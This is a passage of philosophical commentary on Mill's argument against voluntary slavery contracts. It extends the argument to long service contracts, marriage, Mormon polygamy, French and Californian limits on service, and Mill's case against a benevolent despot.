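Straight after the slavery passage, Mill turns to far more common promises, such as working for somebody for years or staying married for life, which some people come to regret. If a court should not force an unwilling slave back to his master, perhaps it should not force an unwilling servant back to his employer or hold an unwilling wife to her marriage. Mill starts from the views of Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wrote his essay on the proper limits of government in 1791–92. It appeared in English in 1854 as *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, and a modern edition is titled *The Limits of State Action*.

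### Humboldt's scale of promises

Humboldt thinks the state should do nothing except keep people secure. That includes enforcing agreements, because someone who hands over property and then tries to take it back threatens the other party's security. In his eleventh chapter he gives the state a second duty, to take care that "a moment's want of reflection" does not hold a person back for years. People never foresee the future perfectly, and some obligations restrict them so tightly that they cannot develop their powers, which Humboldt considers the main purpose of freedom. His rules for different promises follow, with some invented examples.

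| What the promise does | Example | What the state should do |
|---|---|---|
| makes the person a tool of another | slavery | never enforce it, but not forbid it |
| concerns feelings or beliefs | a promise never to change one's religion | never enforce it, but not forbid it |
| endangers other people's rights | a plan to rob a neighbour | forbid it |
| shapes the person's whole existence | marriage | let either party leave at any time, without giving reasons |
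| restricts the person more narrowly | service in a household | enforce it for a limited period, then only if the parties renew it |
| transfers things | the sale of a field | enforce it without a time limit |

Humboldt would let master and slave carry out their contract for as long as both are willing, which is very close to the position Ten later worked out for Mill.

Humboldt's rule for service also helps with a question Ten left open, how often a renewable "slavery" contract should come up for renewal. Humboldt gives no figures, but he says the period should depend on how severely the contract restricts a person and on the nature of the work. A gardener who comes every Tuesday might reasonably sign for ten years, and a servant who lives in the house for one or two. Until the period ends, neither party may leave without the other's agreement. Marriage affects so much of a person's life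 and feelings that either spouse may leave at any time. On this scheme, the courts should not enforce a promise that both covers a great deal of someone's life and holds him for a long time.

The parties cannot waive this time limit. Humboldt considers the objection that the limit is a favour from the law, which people are normally free to decline. He replies that people can still promise a lifetime of service and keep the promise. The limit only prevents one party from compelling the other once the period is over. He also thinks that long service and unhappy marriage differ from slavery only in degree. The point at which an employee who has changed his mind becomes a mere tool varies from case to case, so society has to draw a general line.

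There is also a practical argument for this rule. If employees could waive the limit, employers in a strong position would write the waiver into every contract, and the limit would protect only people who could have bargained for it anyway. The rule also restricts, however, people who don't need its protection. A well-advised musician might want to promise fifteen years of concerts in return for a larger advance, but under Humboldt's rule he, like the man of forty, cannot sell a guarantee that lasts beyond the legal period.

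### Why a sale may bind for ever

Humboldt would hold a farmer to the sale of a field even if the farmer regretted it a year later, for several reasons. Buyer and seller seldom have a lasting relationship afterwards. If sales could easily be cancelled, nobody could trade safely. Having to keep one's word is also good for judgment and strength of character. The farmer can do fewer things without his field, but he has lost none of his own energy.

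Humboldt thinks personal service is different because coercion "operates hurtfully on man's noblest powers". He adds that the other party gains less from coercion. A field is just as fertile whether the seller hands it over willingly or not, but a tutor whom a court has ordered to go on teaching will probably teach badly. The employer therefore loses less by releasing the tutor than the buyer of the field would by releasing the seller.

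This second point has the advantage of not depending on any view about what is good for the tutor. But it applies only to work that needs some goodwill. A ditch dug under threat drains the land as well as one dug willingly. So in the ditch-digger's case, Humboldt has to rely on what forced labour does to the worker.

Promises of money also blur the distinction between persons and things. Humboldt says that someone who has wronged another must make amends from all he owns and all he may later earn. Humboldt would even let a creditor imprison an insolvent debtor, though only if the creditor might otherwise lose those future earnings. Suppose a man earns 400 a month and has promised a lender 300 of it for the rest of his life. Because he has promised only money, his promise falls under the rule for things. He is freer than a servant, since he can choose his employer and his trade, but he cannot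 afford to stop working or to take a job he prefers at half the pay. A promise about things can restrict a life almost as much as a promise of service, and Humboldt sets no time limit on it.

Humboldt limits how far a person can bind others after death. An owner may decide who inherits his property, but not how the heir uses it or who gets it next, because such instructions let one generation make laws for another. Debts pass to the heirs, since they reduce what there is to inherit, but a promise of personal service ends when the person who made it dies. Humboldt treats associations similarly. In his view, a society consists of its current members, and a majority of them should be able to decide how to use its funds, whatever the founders wanted.

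### What other people have built on the promise

Mill shares most of Humboldt's doubts. He writes that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from any contract except those about "money or money's worth". But he thinks Humboldt's grounds are too simple, and he says Humboldt's essay was too brief to discuss the premises behind its conclusion. That is a little unfair, because Humboldt does give reasons, though they mostly concern the person whom the promise restricts. His argument about marriage leaves out the children and what the other spouse has given up.

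Suppose a teacher resigns her post to follow her husband abroad, and they have two children. After eight years he wants to leave. Under Humboldt's rule he may do so without giving a reason. On Mill's view, the husband has encouraged her, by his promise and his conduct, to plan her life around him, and so has a new moral obligation to her. Other considerations may override that obligation, but he cannot ignore it. He also has obligations to the children, whom the marriage has "called into existence", and whether the marriage continues will greatly affect how he can meet them.

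Mill denies that such obligations require anyone to keep a contract "at all costs to the happiness of the reluctant party". Humboldt thought they should make no difference to a person's legal freedom to leave, and Mill says they should not make much. But Mill holds that they make a great difference to a person's moral freedom to leave. A husband who leaves without giving proper weight to what happens to his wife and children is morally responsible for the wrong he does them, even though no court should stop him.

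The proper role of public opinion is less clear. Mill would not let opinion hold a slave to his contract. But a husband who walks out carelessly harms other people, so the liberty principle allows his neighbours to condemn him. If they condemn everyone who leaves, their disapproval could keep people in marriages that the law allows them to end. Mill could answer that neighbours should blame a husband only for leaving carelessly. That distinction is sound, but outsiders will often find it hard to apply.

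The law can still make the husband support his children. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Mill says that if a man fails to do this through idleness or any other avoidable cause, the state may force him to, "by compulsory labour, if no other means are available". Yet Mill told Henry George that labour contracts binding immigrants to particular persons amounted to slavery. The cases differ because an immigrant's contract compels him to work for an employer who could have hired somebody else, whereas the father's children depend on him and never accepted the risk that he would leave.

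Mill did not mean any of this as an argument against divorce. He says his remarks are hardly needed on that question, because people usually discuss it as if only the children's interests mattered.

The same reasoning applies to a slave who changes his mind, although Mill does not use it that way. A master who has paid for a hospital has also relied on the slave's promise. The slave may owe him an explanation and perhaps some of the money, but not the rest of his life.

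### Deciding "irrevocably now"

In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill argues that governments should generally leave people to manage their own affairs, since people usually know their own interests best. He then lists exceptions. The first covers people who cannot judge for themselves, such as young children. The second, which bears on lasting promises, arises when someone tries "to decide irrevocably now" what will be best for him at some distant time.

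Mill says we should trust a person's judgment about his own interests when it rests on actual experience, especially present experience. We have no such reason to trust a judgment he formed before he had any experience and may not reverse "even after experience has condemned it". As in the slavery passage, if someone cannot leave, his staying is no fresh evidence that the arrangement is good for him. The only evidence is that he once agreed to it, and Mill calls this "next to null" when the person agreed, perhaps at an early age, without really knowing what he was undertaking.

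An invented example shows how much evidence a binding promise removes. Suppose 100 people agree to work for the same employer, and each year 5 per cent of those still content come to regret it permanently.

| Length of the promise | Still content at the end | Want to leave by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90 | 10 |
| 7 years | 70 | 30 |
| 20 years | 36 | 64 |
| 40 years | 13 | 87 |

If these 100 workers were free to leave, about 36 would remain after twenty years, and an inspector could reasonably assume that the job suited them. If they were bound to stay, he would find all 100 and could not tell from their presence which 64 wanted to go. The rate of regret would differ between jobs, but whenever some people come to regret a promise, their original agreement becomes a worse guide to what they want now the longer the promise lasts.

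This is Mill's fullest statement of the argument about evidence. It applies even to calm and well-informed people, because no one at twenty has experienced being forty.

People sometimes do have relevant experience before they bind themselves. A housekeeper may have worked for the same family for twenty years on yearly contracts, and now want to promise them the next twenty in return for a cottage. She knows what the work is like. But her employer may die next year and leave the house to a bullying son, and she will have given up the power to respond.

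Mill mentions both problems in one sentence: people lack experience before they decide, and they cannot reverse the decision afterwards. He does not say whether either would be enough on its own. If inexperience is what matters, the law could let people bind themselves for life after a long enough trial, and the man of forty might qualify after a few years as a slave. If irreversibility is enough by itself, no trial would be long enough. The slavery passage suggests that irreversibility is enough, because Mill complains there that the slave's position lacks the support of his "voluntarily remaining in it", and does not mention whether the slave had tried it first.

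### The safeguards Mill proposes

Mill thinks the law should be "extremely jealous" of lasting promises, though it need not refuse to recognize all of them. It should refuse to enforce those whose obligations a person cannot competently judge in advance. If it enforces any others, it should take every precaution to ensure that people make them with foresight and deliberation. Since it does not let the parties revoke such a promise themselves, it should release them if they make a sufficient case to an impartial authority. Mill thinks this applies especially to marriage, which he calls the most important engagement for life.

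Under these rules, a couple might have to wait six months before the wedding, and a wife who later wanted to leave would have to convince a court. This is much stricter than Humboldt's position, which would let her leave without giving a reason. It is also somewhat at odds with Mill's view in *On Liberty* that a spouse's obligations should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave.

Humboldt's rule seems to follow better from Mill's own premises, at least as far as the wife's good is concerned. She is judging from present experience, which Mill says makes a person's judgment trustworthy, while the judge has no experience of her marriage. If he sends her back because he finds her reasons insufficient, he prefers the guess she made at her wedding to what she has learned since. A court is more useful for protecting other people. It can divide the couple's property, decide how much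 the husband should pay the teacher who gave up her post, and arrange for the children, all without deciding whether the wife has good enough reasons to leave.

Earlier in the *Principles*, discussing which promises deserve enforcement, Mill argues that once a state refuses to enforce a contract for slavery, it must also consider whether to enforce long service to one employer, work at very low wages or for very long hours, and a marriage that one spouse has deliberately chosen to end. He does not settle these cases there, but treats them all as matters of expediency for the legislator.

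He also observes that few countries enforce a marriage agreement whose terms differ from those set by law. Courts would not usually have recognized a couple's agreement to marry for ten years with an option to renew. This weakens the argument that a country that forbids divorce is only holding people to what they freely promised, because they had no legal way to marry for a shorter term.

### The French rule against perpetual service

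French legislators limited promises of service soon after Humboldt wrote. The Civil Code of 1804, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024), lets people hire out their services only for a period of time or for a particular undertaking. A law of 1890 added that either party may end a contract of service that has no fixed length, though the one who ends it may have to pay damages. Neither party can waive in advance the right to claim those damages. French law therefore protects the party who stays as well as the one who leaves, which partly answers Mill's complaint about Humboldt.

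The modern code has a wider rule that covers every kind of contract. In the French Ministry of Justice's English translation, article 1210 begins: "Perpetual undertakings are prohibited." The article sets no penalty, but it allows either party to end a perpetual undertaking in the same way as a contract of indefinite length, by giving the notice the contract requires or, failing that, reasonable notice. Someone who has promised to serve for ever can therefore leave by giving notice, and the other party can end the arrangement in the same way.

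The parties to a fixed-length contract must perform it to the end, but neither can insist on renewing it. If they carry on afterwards, the code treats them as having made a new contract of indefinite length, which either can end by giving notice. Because the worker is then free to leave, his staying is the sort of evidence Mill was looking for. However, the old article on service sets no maximum length. Read literally, it would allow a man of twenty to commit himself to fifty years of service, and a court would have to decide whether such a contract was effectively perpetual.

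### Seven years in California

California's Labor Code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2855*, bars anyone from enforcing a personal service contract, other than an apprenticeship, against an employee more than seven years after the service began. If the employee voluntarily stays on, the old contract serves only as a guide to what he should earn. Unlike Humboldt's rule, which releases both parties, this one limits enforcement only against the employee.

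The seven-year limit does not follow from any principle. The original rule of 1872, quoted in Mondaq's *Seven Years Hard Labor*, set the limit at two years. Legislators amended the rule in 1901, 1919 and 1931, according to LegIntent's *Labor Code Section 2855* (2023), before moving it into the Labor Code in 1937. At the invented rate of regret used above, lengthening the limit from two years to seven would raise the number of workers who wanted to leave by the end from 10 in every 100 to 30.

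Since 1987 the state has treated recording artists differently. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 983 (Kalra)* (2022), an analysis of a bill to change the law, says the legislature made this exception in response to record companies. The companies said that they spend heavily on new artists, most of whom never succeed, and that the few who do could walk away after seven years still owing albums. A singer may still leave after seven years if she gives written notice, but the company can then sue her for the value of the albums she has not delivered. The committee says this can easily come to millions of dollars for a successful singer.

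The companies' argument resembled Mill's point that other people build plans on a promise. Suppose a company spends 1 million dollars on each of ten singers. Nine fail, and the tenth earns it 2 million a year once she becomes famous. If she becomes famous at once, seven years of her work bring in 14 million, and the company makes a profit. If it takes four years, the company has only three years to benefit, so it earns 6 million and loses 4 million overall. A company that expects this will sign fewer unknown singers or offer them less. The artists' side replied that young singers have little bargaining power when they sign, and that the threat of damages keeps them in bad contracts long after they succeed.

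A singer in this position has the freedom Humboldt wanted for her, because no court will make her sing. She owes money instead, and he and Mill both treat money as something a person may promise without limit. But a debt of several million dollars can keep her in the recording studio nearly as effectively as a court order to perform.

The bill that the committee analysed would have reduced the debt, so that a singer who left after seven years had to repay only the advances she had received for albums she never delivered. The company would have recovered some of what it had spent in reliance on her promise, but none of the profit it had hoped to make. Mill's remarks do not settle whether she owes that profit too, since he mentions the other party's expectations as well as what that party has staked. But if, as Mill says, such obligations should make little difference to anyone's legal freedom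 to leave, that favours the smaller sum. In August 2026, Public.Law still showed the 1987 exception in the code.

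## Plural marriage: is the wrong permanence or total subjection?

A right to leave limits how long a promise can hold someone, but not what the other party may demand in the meantime. A wife who is free to divorce her husband might still have to obey him in everything until she does. Mill came close to addressing this problem when he discussed the Mormons, members of a then-new American church that allowed a man to have several wives. He was more permissive about their marriages than about slavery contracts. Comparing the two cases may show whether he objected to slavery because it lasts for life or because it covers everything the slave does.

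### The settlement in the desert

In *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill opposes sending an expedition to Utah to make the Mormons conform. Many people in England said such an expedition would be right. The Mormons had settled in Utah after a mob killed their founder and others drove them out of the places where they first lived.

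Mill says nobody disapproves of polygamy more than he does. He calls it "a direct infraction" of the principle of liberty, because it binds the women and frees the men from equal obligations to them. But he thinks the women enter it as voluntarily as women enter any other marriage. Custom, he says, teaches women that marriage is "the one thing needful", so many would rather be one of several wives than not be a wife at all.

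Mill would let the Mormons live under whatever laws they please, provided they allow "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone dissatisfied and do not attack other nations. Other countries need not recognize their marriages. Outsiders may send missionaries to preach against polygamy, but they should not step in by force while the women have not asked for help.

Mill would not stop women from entering plural marriages, even though they lose a good deal of freedom. Ten uses their case to support his view that slavery is different because the loss of freedom is both complete and permanent, but he does not say whether either feature alone would be enough to set slavery apart.

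Mill also asks a different practical question in each case. In the slavery case he asks whether English courts should help a master keep his slave, and in the polygamy case whether foreigners should use force to change how people live in Utah. He could consistently say no to both. Since England need not recognize a Mormon marriage, an English court would not send a runaway third wife back to her husband, just as it would not send a runaway slave back to his master. Mill's tolerance of polygamy is therefore much like his tolerance of a man who willingly keeps serving a master.

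Mill's condition about departure is weaker than it looks because it concerns leaving the community, and a woman may want to leave her husband but stay near her children, neighbours and church. In a chapter of Ten's collection of essays on *On Liberty*, Wendy Donner objects that Mill treats the Mormons as if they all wanted the same thing. Some women might prefer monogamy to either polygamy or exile, and Mill does not consider them.

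### Four kinds of arrangement

Slavery for life is both total and irrevocable. To find out which feature matters to Mill, we need cases that have only one of them.

| | The person cannot take it back | The person can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| **It covers all of a person's choices** | slavery for life | a promise to obey someone in everything, which the person may end at any time |
| **It covers only some of them** | sterilization, or the loss of a limb | an ordinary job |

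For Mill, irrevocability alone does not seem enough to condemn an arrangement. Suppose a woman of thirty-five with three children asks a surgeon to sterilize her permanently. She can still decide where to live, what work to do and whom to marry. Since Mill makes the individual sovereign over her own body, he would almost certainly leave the decision to her. *Mill on consensual domination* (Lovett 2009) gives more ordinary examples. A man who sells a painting cannot demand it back, and people who have children lose a lot of freedom for good. Mill does accept laws that forbid couples to marry unless they can support a family, but he wants to protect the children and other workers, not the parents' freedom.

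Permanence worries Mill more when it gives somebody else a lasting claim. The surgeon has no authority over the woman after the operation. But if a music teacher promised to teach her neighbour's children, and later his grandchildren, every Monday for the rest of her life, Mill would probably want her to be able to withdraw, even though the promise takes up little of her time. He doubts that any promise should be wholly binding unless it concerns money. So he has some objection to irrevocable promises that fall far short of total subjection, though he states it much more cautiously than his objection to slavery.

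Total subjection alone does not explain Mill's objection, because his argument does not condemn a promise of complete obedience that the person can end at any time. A disciple might let a religious teacher decide what he eats, reads and wears, and when he sleeps, while remaining free to leave. Under the liberty principle, his friends may warn him but not drag him away. A court has nothing to enforce against him, because he can end the promise by refusing an order.

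But the disciple's obedience is not quite total, since he still decides each day whether to go on obeying. A slave has lost that choice too, so irrevocability affects how much a person gives up as well as for how long. This is why Mill can write that the slave gives up "any future use" of his liberty, which would not be true of the disciple, however strict his teacher.

The combination of permanence and total subjection fits Mill's legal verdicts best. He is certain that courts should not uphold slavery for life, doubtful about narrower promises that last forever, and willing to leave the disciple alone. But he morally condemns Mormon polygamy even on the assumption that the women can leave, so he must think there is something wrong with subjection itself.

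### Six years in the army

Army enlistment does not fit neatly into any of the four cells. Suppose a man of twenty signs up for six years. His officers decide where he lives and when he gets up, and they may send him somewhere he is likely to be killed. If he leaves early, he goes to prison.

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill says that most slaves have a "fixed task", as a soldier does, and control their own time within certain limits when off duty. If this makes a soldier's subjection only partial, then most slaves' subjection is partial too. Slavery is total only if we judge it by what the master may demand rather than what he usually demands. He could call the slave back to work at midnight for any reason. An officer could wake a soldier too, but army rules limit what he may order and why.

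The time limit also makes a difference. *On Liberty* does not say what to do about slavery for a fixed term, but the article *Voluntary Slavery* does. It rejects lifelong slavery contracts because people may be wrong about what sort of life will fulfil them, but holds that the law should enforce contracts for a fixed term. On that view enlistment raises no problem, since the soldier gets his freedom back at twenty-six, although a soldier who is killed before then never gets it back.

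Mill could not justify treating soldiers differently by the time limit alone, because he condemned fixed-term contracts that bound Chinese immigrants to particular employers. A better reason is that he lets society compel people to do their fair share in the common defence, in the first chapter of *On Liberty*, and a soldier who deserts may endanger his comrades.

Suppose a shopping arcade hired a night guard on the same terms as the soldier, including prison if he left within six years. The guard would give up as much of his life, and for as long, but Mill would hardly want the state to imprison him for resigning. The two cases differ in how leaving affects other people, which the table does not show.

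### Subjection to a kind husband

Lovett is mainly interested in what he calls consensual domination, in which people agree to live under someone else's unchecked power. He reads Mill's ban on slavery contracts as an exception to an exception. On this reading, society may prevent people from harming others, except when the person harmed has consented, but it may still refuse to uphold a slavery contract even though the slave consented. Lovett thinks his example of the kindly master shows that Mill cannot justify the second exception as long as he understands freedom as the absence of interference.

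On Lovett's reading, the Mill of *On Liberty* can object to a husband who constantly interferes with his wife without her consent, and to a marriage she can't leave. He cannot object to a husband's legal power over a wife who has genuinely agreed to it and can leave when she likes. He also cannot explain why she is unfree if her husband never uses that power. Lovett thinks this is why the only thing Mill asks of the Mormons on the women's behalf is the freedom to leave.

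Lovett argues that by 1869 Mill still wanted wives to be able to leave but no longer thought that was enough, and condemned the subjection of women even when they consented to it. Lovett does not find this paternalistic, because Mill never proposed to stop women from marrying. Mill wanted to give wives equal rights and open other occupations to women, so that they would not have to put themselves under a man's power to have a decent life.

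Lovett is less satisfied with Mill's reasons. In his positive case for equality, Mill appeals to its results, such as better-educated children, a larger supply of talent and happier women. Lovett asks whether we should give up on equality if subjection turned out to produce more happiness overall. He thinks we plainly should not, and that the older idea of freedom would have given Mill a better answer.

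Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, argues that Mill understood that unchecked power can make a person unfree. He points to the opening pages of *On Liberty*, where Mill writes approvingly of patriots who set limits to a ruler's power and says that "this limitation was what they meant by liberty". Such limits protect people from what a ruler might do as well as what he does. Beaumont also quotes an 1870 speech in which Mill says that he and his allies stand up for "the equal liberty of all", not for one person's liberty to enslave the rest.

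Mill's remarks about good husbands support Beaumont to some extent. Mill admits that most men treat their wives much better than the law requires, but he replies that few absolute kings torture their subjects for pleasure either, and that laws have to be "adapted, not to good men, but to bad". But this is mainly an argument about risk. If the law gives every husband the same power, some will abuse it, and nobody can reliably identify them when they marry. That is a strong reason to abolish the power, and it answers Lovett in practice. It doesn't quite answer Lovett in theory, because it doesn't show that a woman whose husband was certain to remain kind would be unfree.

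Ellerman has no such difficulty, because he thinks treating a person as a non-person is always illegitimate, even with their consent. One of his examples is coverture, the legal doctrine under which a wife's legal identity merged with her husband's. On this view, a wife's subjection is wrong even if she can end it tomorrow. Mill also attacked the doctrine, observing that the couple were treated as "one person in law" to give the husband his wife's property, but never to give her his. But Mill has to base his objection on what subjection does to people, whereas Ellerman relies on inalienable rights.

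### Wives raised to submit

An English wife in 1869 was much closer to the slave for life than to the disciple. She vowed to obey her husband until one of them died, and whatever she owned became his unless her family had made a special settlement. If she left, Mill says, she could take neither her children nor anything that was rightfully hers. Her husband could force her to return, or let her go and seize whatever she earned. A court could order a legal separation only for desertion or extreme cruelty.

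Mill remarks that if society offers women nothing but servitude, it ought at least to let them change masters until they find a good one. He says he is not proposing this, and he sets aside the question of divorce with remarriage. But he calls the free choice of servitude "the only, though a most insufficient, alleviation". This is the closest he comes to directly judging subjection that is total but revocable, and he treats being able to leave as an improvement that does not end the servitude.

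Defenders of the law replied that women accepted their position. Mill answers in the first chapter of *The Subjection of Women* that many did not, and that thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote. Others kept quiet because a wife who complained of violence usually had to go back to the man who had hurt her. Mill also thinks that people under long-established power always begin by complaining only of its abuse, not of the power itself.

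Mill's most important answer is that women were brought up to accept subjection. Most slave-owners needed only obedience and could get it through fear, but men also wanted their wives' affection. They wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", so they used education to make women willing. Girls learned from their earliest years that a woman should submit to others and live for them. As adults, they depended on their husbands for every pleasure and could seldom gain social standing except through them. Mill thinks it would have been a miracle if women brought up this way had not made being attractive to men their chief aim.

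This weakens part of Mill's earlier argument about the Mormons. He had told outsiders not to interfere while everyone directly concerned appeared satisfied and the women had not asked for help. But by his own later account, women in their position would seldom ask. He had noticed in 1859 that custom shaped their choices, but he used this only to explain their consent, not to question how much it should count. He could still oppose an invasion, which might well have made the women's lives worse, but he could not treat their silence as good evidence that they were content.

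### Free to go and unable to leave

An arrangement that people can legally end may become impossible to end in practice. Suppose a seamstress earns 20 a month and needs 12 to live on. She marries into a remote settlement where the law allows any wife to leave, and stops working for money. If her earning power falls by 5 per cent a year, she could earn slightly less than 12 after ten years. If she also had children to feed and needed 18, she would be unable to earn enough within three years. The numbers are invented, but they show how she can lose the ability to leave without deciding to give it up and without any change in the law.

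This kind of dependence is partly about money and partly about who else would suffer if the wife left. If the settlement's courts always gave the children to the father, a woman with plenty of savings might still stay. She would be free to leave her husband, but she would lose her children, and few mothers would accept that.

People can also lose the skills they need to live independently. Ten quotes Mill's remark in the *Principles of Political Economy* that stopping people from acting on their own judgment tends to "starve" some of their bodily or mental faculties. Mill was writing about legal restraints, but a husband who makes every decision can have the same effect. After twenty years, his wife may never have rented a room, dealt with a bank or travelled alone. She could learn, as many widows have had to, but may not believe she can.

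Changed wishes are harder to deal with. A wife may have savings, a trade and a sister who would take her in, yet have no desire to leave. That is fine in a happy marriage, but more troubling if the people around her have worked since her childhood to make leaving unthinkable. Donner quotes the political philosopher Will Kymlicka's observation that some isolated groups try to raise children to be "unable to conceive of leaving" or of succeeding outside. Such a person may stay because she likes her life or because she cannot imagine another, and an outsider may be unable to tell which. This weakens Mill's argument about evidence, because her staying no longer shows much about whether she likes her life.

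Donner thinks Mill's own principles provide a remedy. If adults are to choose their own lives, children have a right to an education that prepares them to do so, and the state should protect that right against their parents if necessary. Mill wanted the state to require every child to be educated and to check this with yearly public examinations. But he seems to have made the examinations on religion and other disputed subjects voluntary, and he let parents decide what their children learned about those subjects. A girl in the settlement might pass every compulsory test and still never seriously consider any marriage but a plural one. Donner complains, with some justice, that Mill worried too much about the state's power over children's minds and too little about their parents'.

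For adults, the state could make leaving easier without overruling anyone who wants to stay. It could pay for lodgings and training, and its courts could decide the custody of children without automatically favouring the father. Mill treats questions about helping people separately from questions about restraining them, so the liberty principle does not rule out this help. He objects to government help on three other grounds: people often do things better for themselves, they learn from doing them, and, most importantly in his view, unnecessary help adds to the government's power. The first two objections have little force when a woman has no money and nowhere to go, and a few lodgings and training courses would add little to the government's power.

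Such help would also show how reliable the women's earlier staying was as evidence that they were content. If 30 out of 100 wives left in the first year after the state opened a hostel nearby, they had probably not been staying because they were content. The other 70 wives' decision to stay would be stronger evidence than before, although some of them might never have learned to want anything else.

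## A nation under a good despot: does the argument extend to a people?

Mill compared husbands to absolute kings, and wanted the law to guard against the bad ones. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), his main work on politics, he takes on the harder case of a king who rules well. People had long said that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a nation could be sure of getting a good despot. Mill calls this "a radical and most pernicious misconception". His reply is the nearest he comes to asking whether a whole people may give up its freedom, which he thought no single person could validly do.

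### What a good despot does to his subjects

Mill grants for the sake of argument that the despot makes good laws, taxes lightly and fairly, and appoints the best people, though he points out that this is a large concession. The despot would have to know in detail what every office in every district was doing, with no more hours in the day than anyone else. Otherwise, he would have to choose many honest and able officials, including the few who need no supervision. No human king could do all this, though an AI system might come closer. Mill then sets the difficulty aside because he thinks even a despot who ruled this well would damage his people.

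The people's intelligence suffers first. Few people think hard about a question when their conclusions can have no effect. Under an absolute ruler, they can at most make suggestions, and only those with an established reputation can expect the ruler to hear theirs. Mill allows that families will still manage their own business, and that some people will study science or train as officials. But most people will understand public affairs about as well as someone who has never handled a tool understands carpentry.

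The people also lose their public feeling. A juror has to weigh interests that are not his own and apply rules meant for everyone's benefit, and Mill thinks that even occasional duties of this kind teach a person to see himself as one of the public. Without such duties, he argues, a person sees his neighbour only as a rival, and the most a reformer could hope to make of the community is "a flock of sheep innocently nibbling the grass side by side."

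Finally, people who leave everything to the government lose the power to resist it and come to accept its mistakes as they accept bad weather. Mill therefore thinks that in a fairly advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one. Augustus, the first Roman emperor, ruled mildly, and Mill believes that nearly two generations of mild rule left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against his successor, Tiberius. Mill adds that a good despot interferes more, because he insists on making his subjects do their own business better, while a bad one may leave them alone once he has satisfied his own pleasures. His example is Colbert, the French minister who laid down by regulation how manufacturers had to make their goods.

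Mill's evidence for these causal claims is fairly thin. He compares free states with despotisms of the same period, such as the Greek cities with the Persian provinces, or Switzerland, Holland and England with Austria and pre-revolutionary France. He attributes the free states' greater prosperity to their freedom. But the countries he compares also differed in trade and geography, and prosperity may have helped some of them become free.

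The argument about intelligence also applies to some democracies. Suppose a citizen spends two hours a year reading about candidates and voting, and does nothing else for the public. If she lost the vote, she would lose very little practice in thinking about public affairs. Mill could accept this, since he relies on juries and parish offices as well as elections. But then a despot who kept juries and parish offices might train his subjects better than a democracy that ran everything from the capital.

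### Free on sufferance

Mill considers a similar despot, who allows a free press, lets towns manage their own affairs and perhaps consults an elected council, but keeps the final power to tax and make laws. Mill concedes that this would remove many of the evils of despotism, but he doubts that it could last, because free discussion produces a public opinion that will sometimes turn against the ruler. If the ruler gives way, he becomes a constitutional king whom nobody can remove. If he refuses, he must either crush the opposition or face a lasting conflict that he will eventually lose.

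Another of his objections does not depend on this prediction. However much liberty the subjects enjoyed, they could never forget that they held it "on sufferance" and that the ruler could lawfully take it back at any moment. They would be "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master." This is close to the older idea of freedom that Lovett thought Mill needed, which holds that a kind master's slave is unfree because of what the master is allowed to do. But Mill's point is partly about the subjects' state of mind, since he writes about what they could never forget. He does not quite say that subjects who forgot would still be unfree.

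Mill accepts absolute power in the form of a temporary dictatorship in "cases of extreme exigency". Free nations have sometimes chosen a dictator to end evils that they could not end by milder means. Mill requires that the power be granted for a strictly limited time and that the dictator use all of it to remove whatever prevents the nation from being free, as he thinks Solon of Athens and Pittacus of Mytilene did in ancient Greece. A dictator who kept perfect order for five years and left on time would still fail this test if he had done nothing for the nation's freedom.

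The second condition may explain why Mill is more lenient here than he was about Chinese immigrants' fixed-term labour contracts, which he called slavery. The immigrants' employers were not using their power to free them. The first condition is harder to secure for a nation than for a worker. A labourer whose seven years are up can ask a court to release him, but a nation whose dictator stays on has to remove him itself, and he may command the army. Augustus held much of his power for terms of five or ten years, which the Senate kept renewing.

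### Laying liberties at a great man's feet

A people may give up their freedom without careful thought. In the first chapter of the same book, Mill lists ways a people who want a free government may fail to keep it. They may be too lazy or timid to defend it, or somebody may trick them out of it. In a moment of discouragement or panic, or "a fit of enthusiasm for an individual", they may surrender their liberties to a great man or trust him with powers that let him overthrow their institutions.

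A soft paternalist looks for defects such as panic, excitement and deception when a person sells himself into slavery. When a people grants power under such conditions, Mill concludes that they are "more or less unfit for liberty" and will probably not enjoy it for long. He does not conclude that the grant is void. He is asking which peoples can make free institutions work, and his answer leaves open whether the great man's opponents owe him obedience.

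It is also harsh on a people who panic once. By Mill's own account, citizens acquire the habits that protect a free government largely by taking part in one, so a people with little practice will be the most likely to give it up. He partly allows for this when he says that even a short period of freedom may have been good for them.

### When the offices employ everyone able

A people can lose control of its affairs without a despot and without deciding to. At the end of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a government that has taken over the roads, railways, banks, insurance offices, universities and charities, and appoints and pays everyone who works in them. Mill says such a country would be free only in name, even if its parliament still met and its newspapers were still free.

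Mill adds that the evil would be greater if the administration were more efficient. At the time, reformers wanted to choose civil servants by competitive examination, and their opponents objected that the ablest people would still prefer other careers. He calls this supposed defect the proposal's "safety-valve", because if the government did attract all the ablest people, nobody outside it would have the experience to criticize or check it.

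A reforming ruler could not do much either. The Tsar can send any one of his officials to Siberia, Mill writes, but he cannot govern without them, and they can veto any decree by not carrying it out. In a more rebellious country the public may start a revolution, but then somebody else gives orders to the same officials and everything goes on much as before. By contrast, Mill thought that any group of Americans of his day left without a government could improvise one, and that no bureaucracy could make such a people put up with anything they disliked.

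Mill describes the officials as slaves too, in their case to their own organization. He expects that without able outside critics they will sink into routine and occasionally rush into half-examined schemes. He wants to spread power as widely as efficiency allows while collecting information at the centre. A central office would gather what each town had learned and pass it on to the others, but it could compel local officials only to obey the law.

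### Is this the slavery argument?

In the chapter on the good despot, Mill never argues that a people cannot be free not to be free, although he calls the despot's subjects and officials slaves. He says in the slavery passage that his reasons are "of far wider application", but the wider applications he goes on to discuss are contracts and marriage.

Mill's argument against a good despot relies mostly on what despotism does to people's development. In *On Liberty*, he explicitly separates this from his main subject. He says that juries, local government and voluntary associations are valuable because they train citizens, and that these are "not questions of liberty" but "questions of development".

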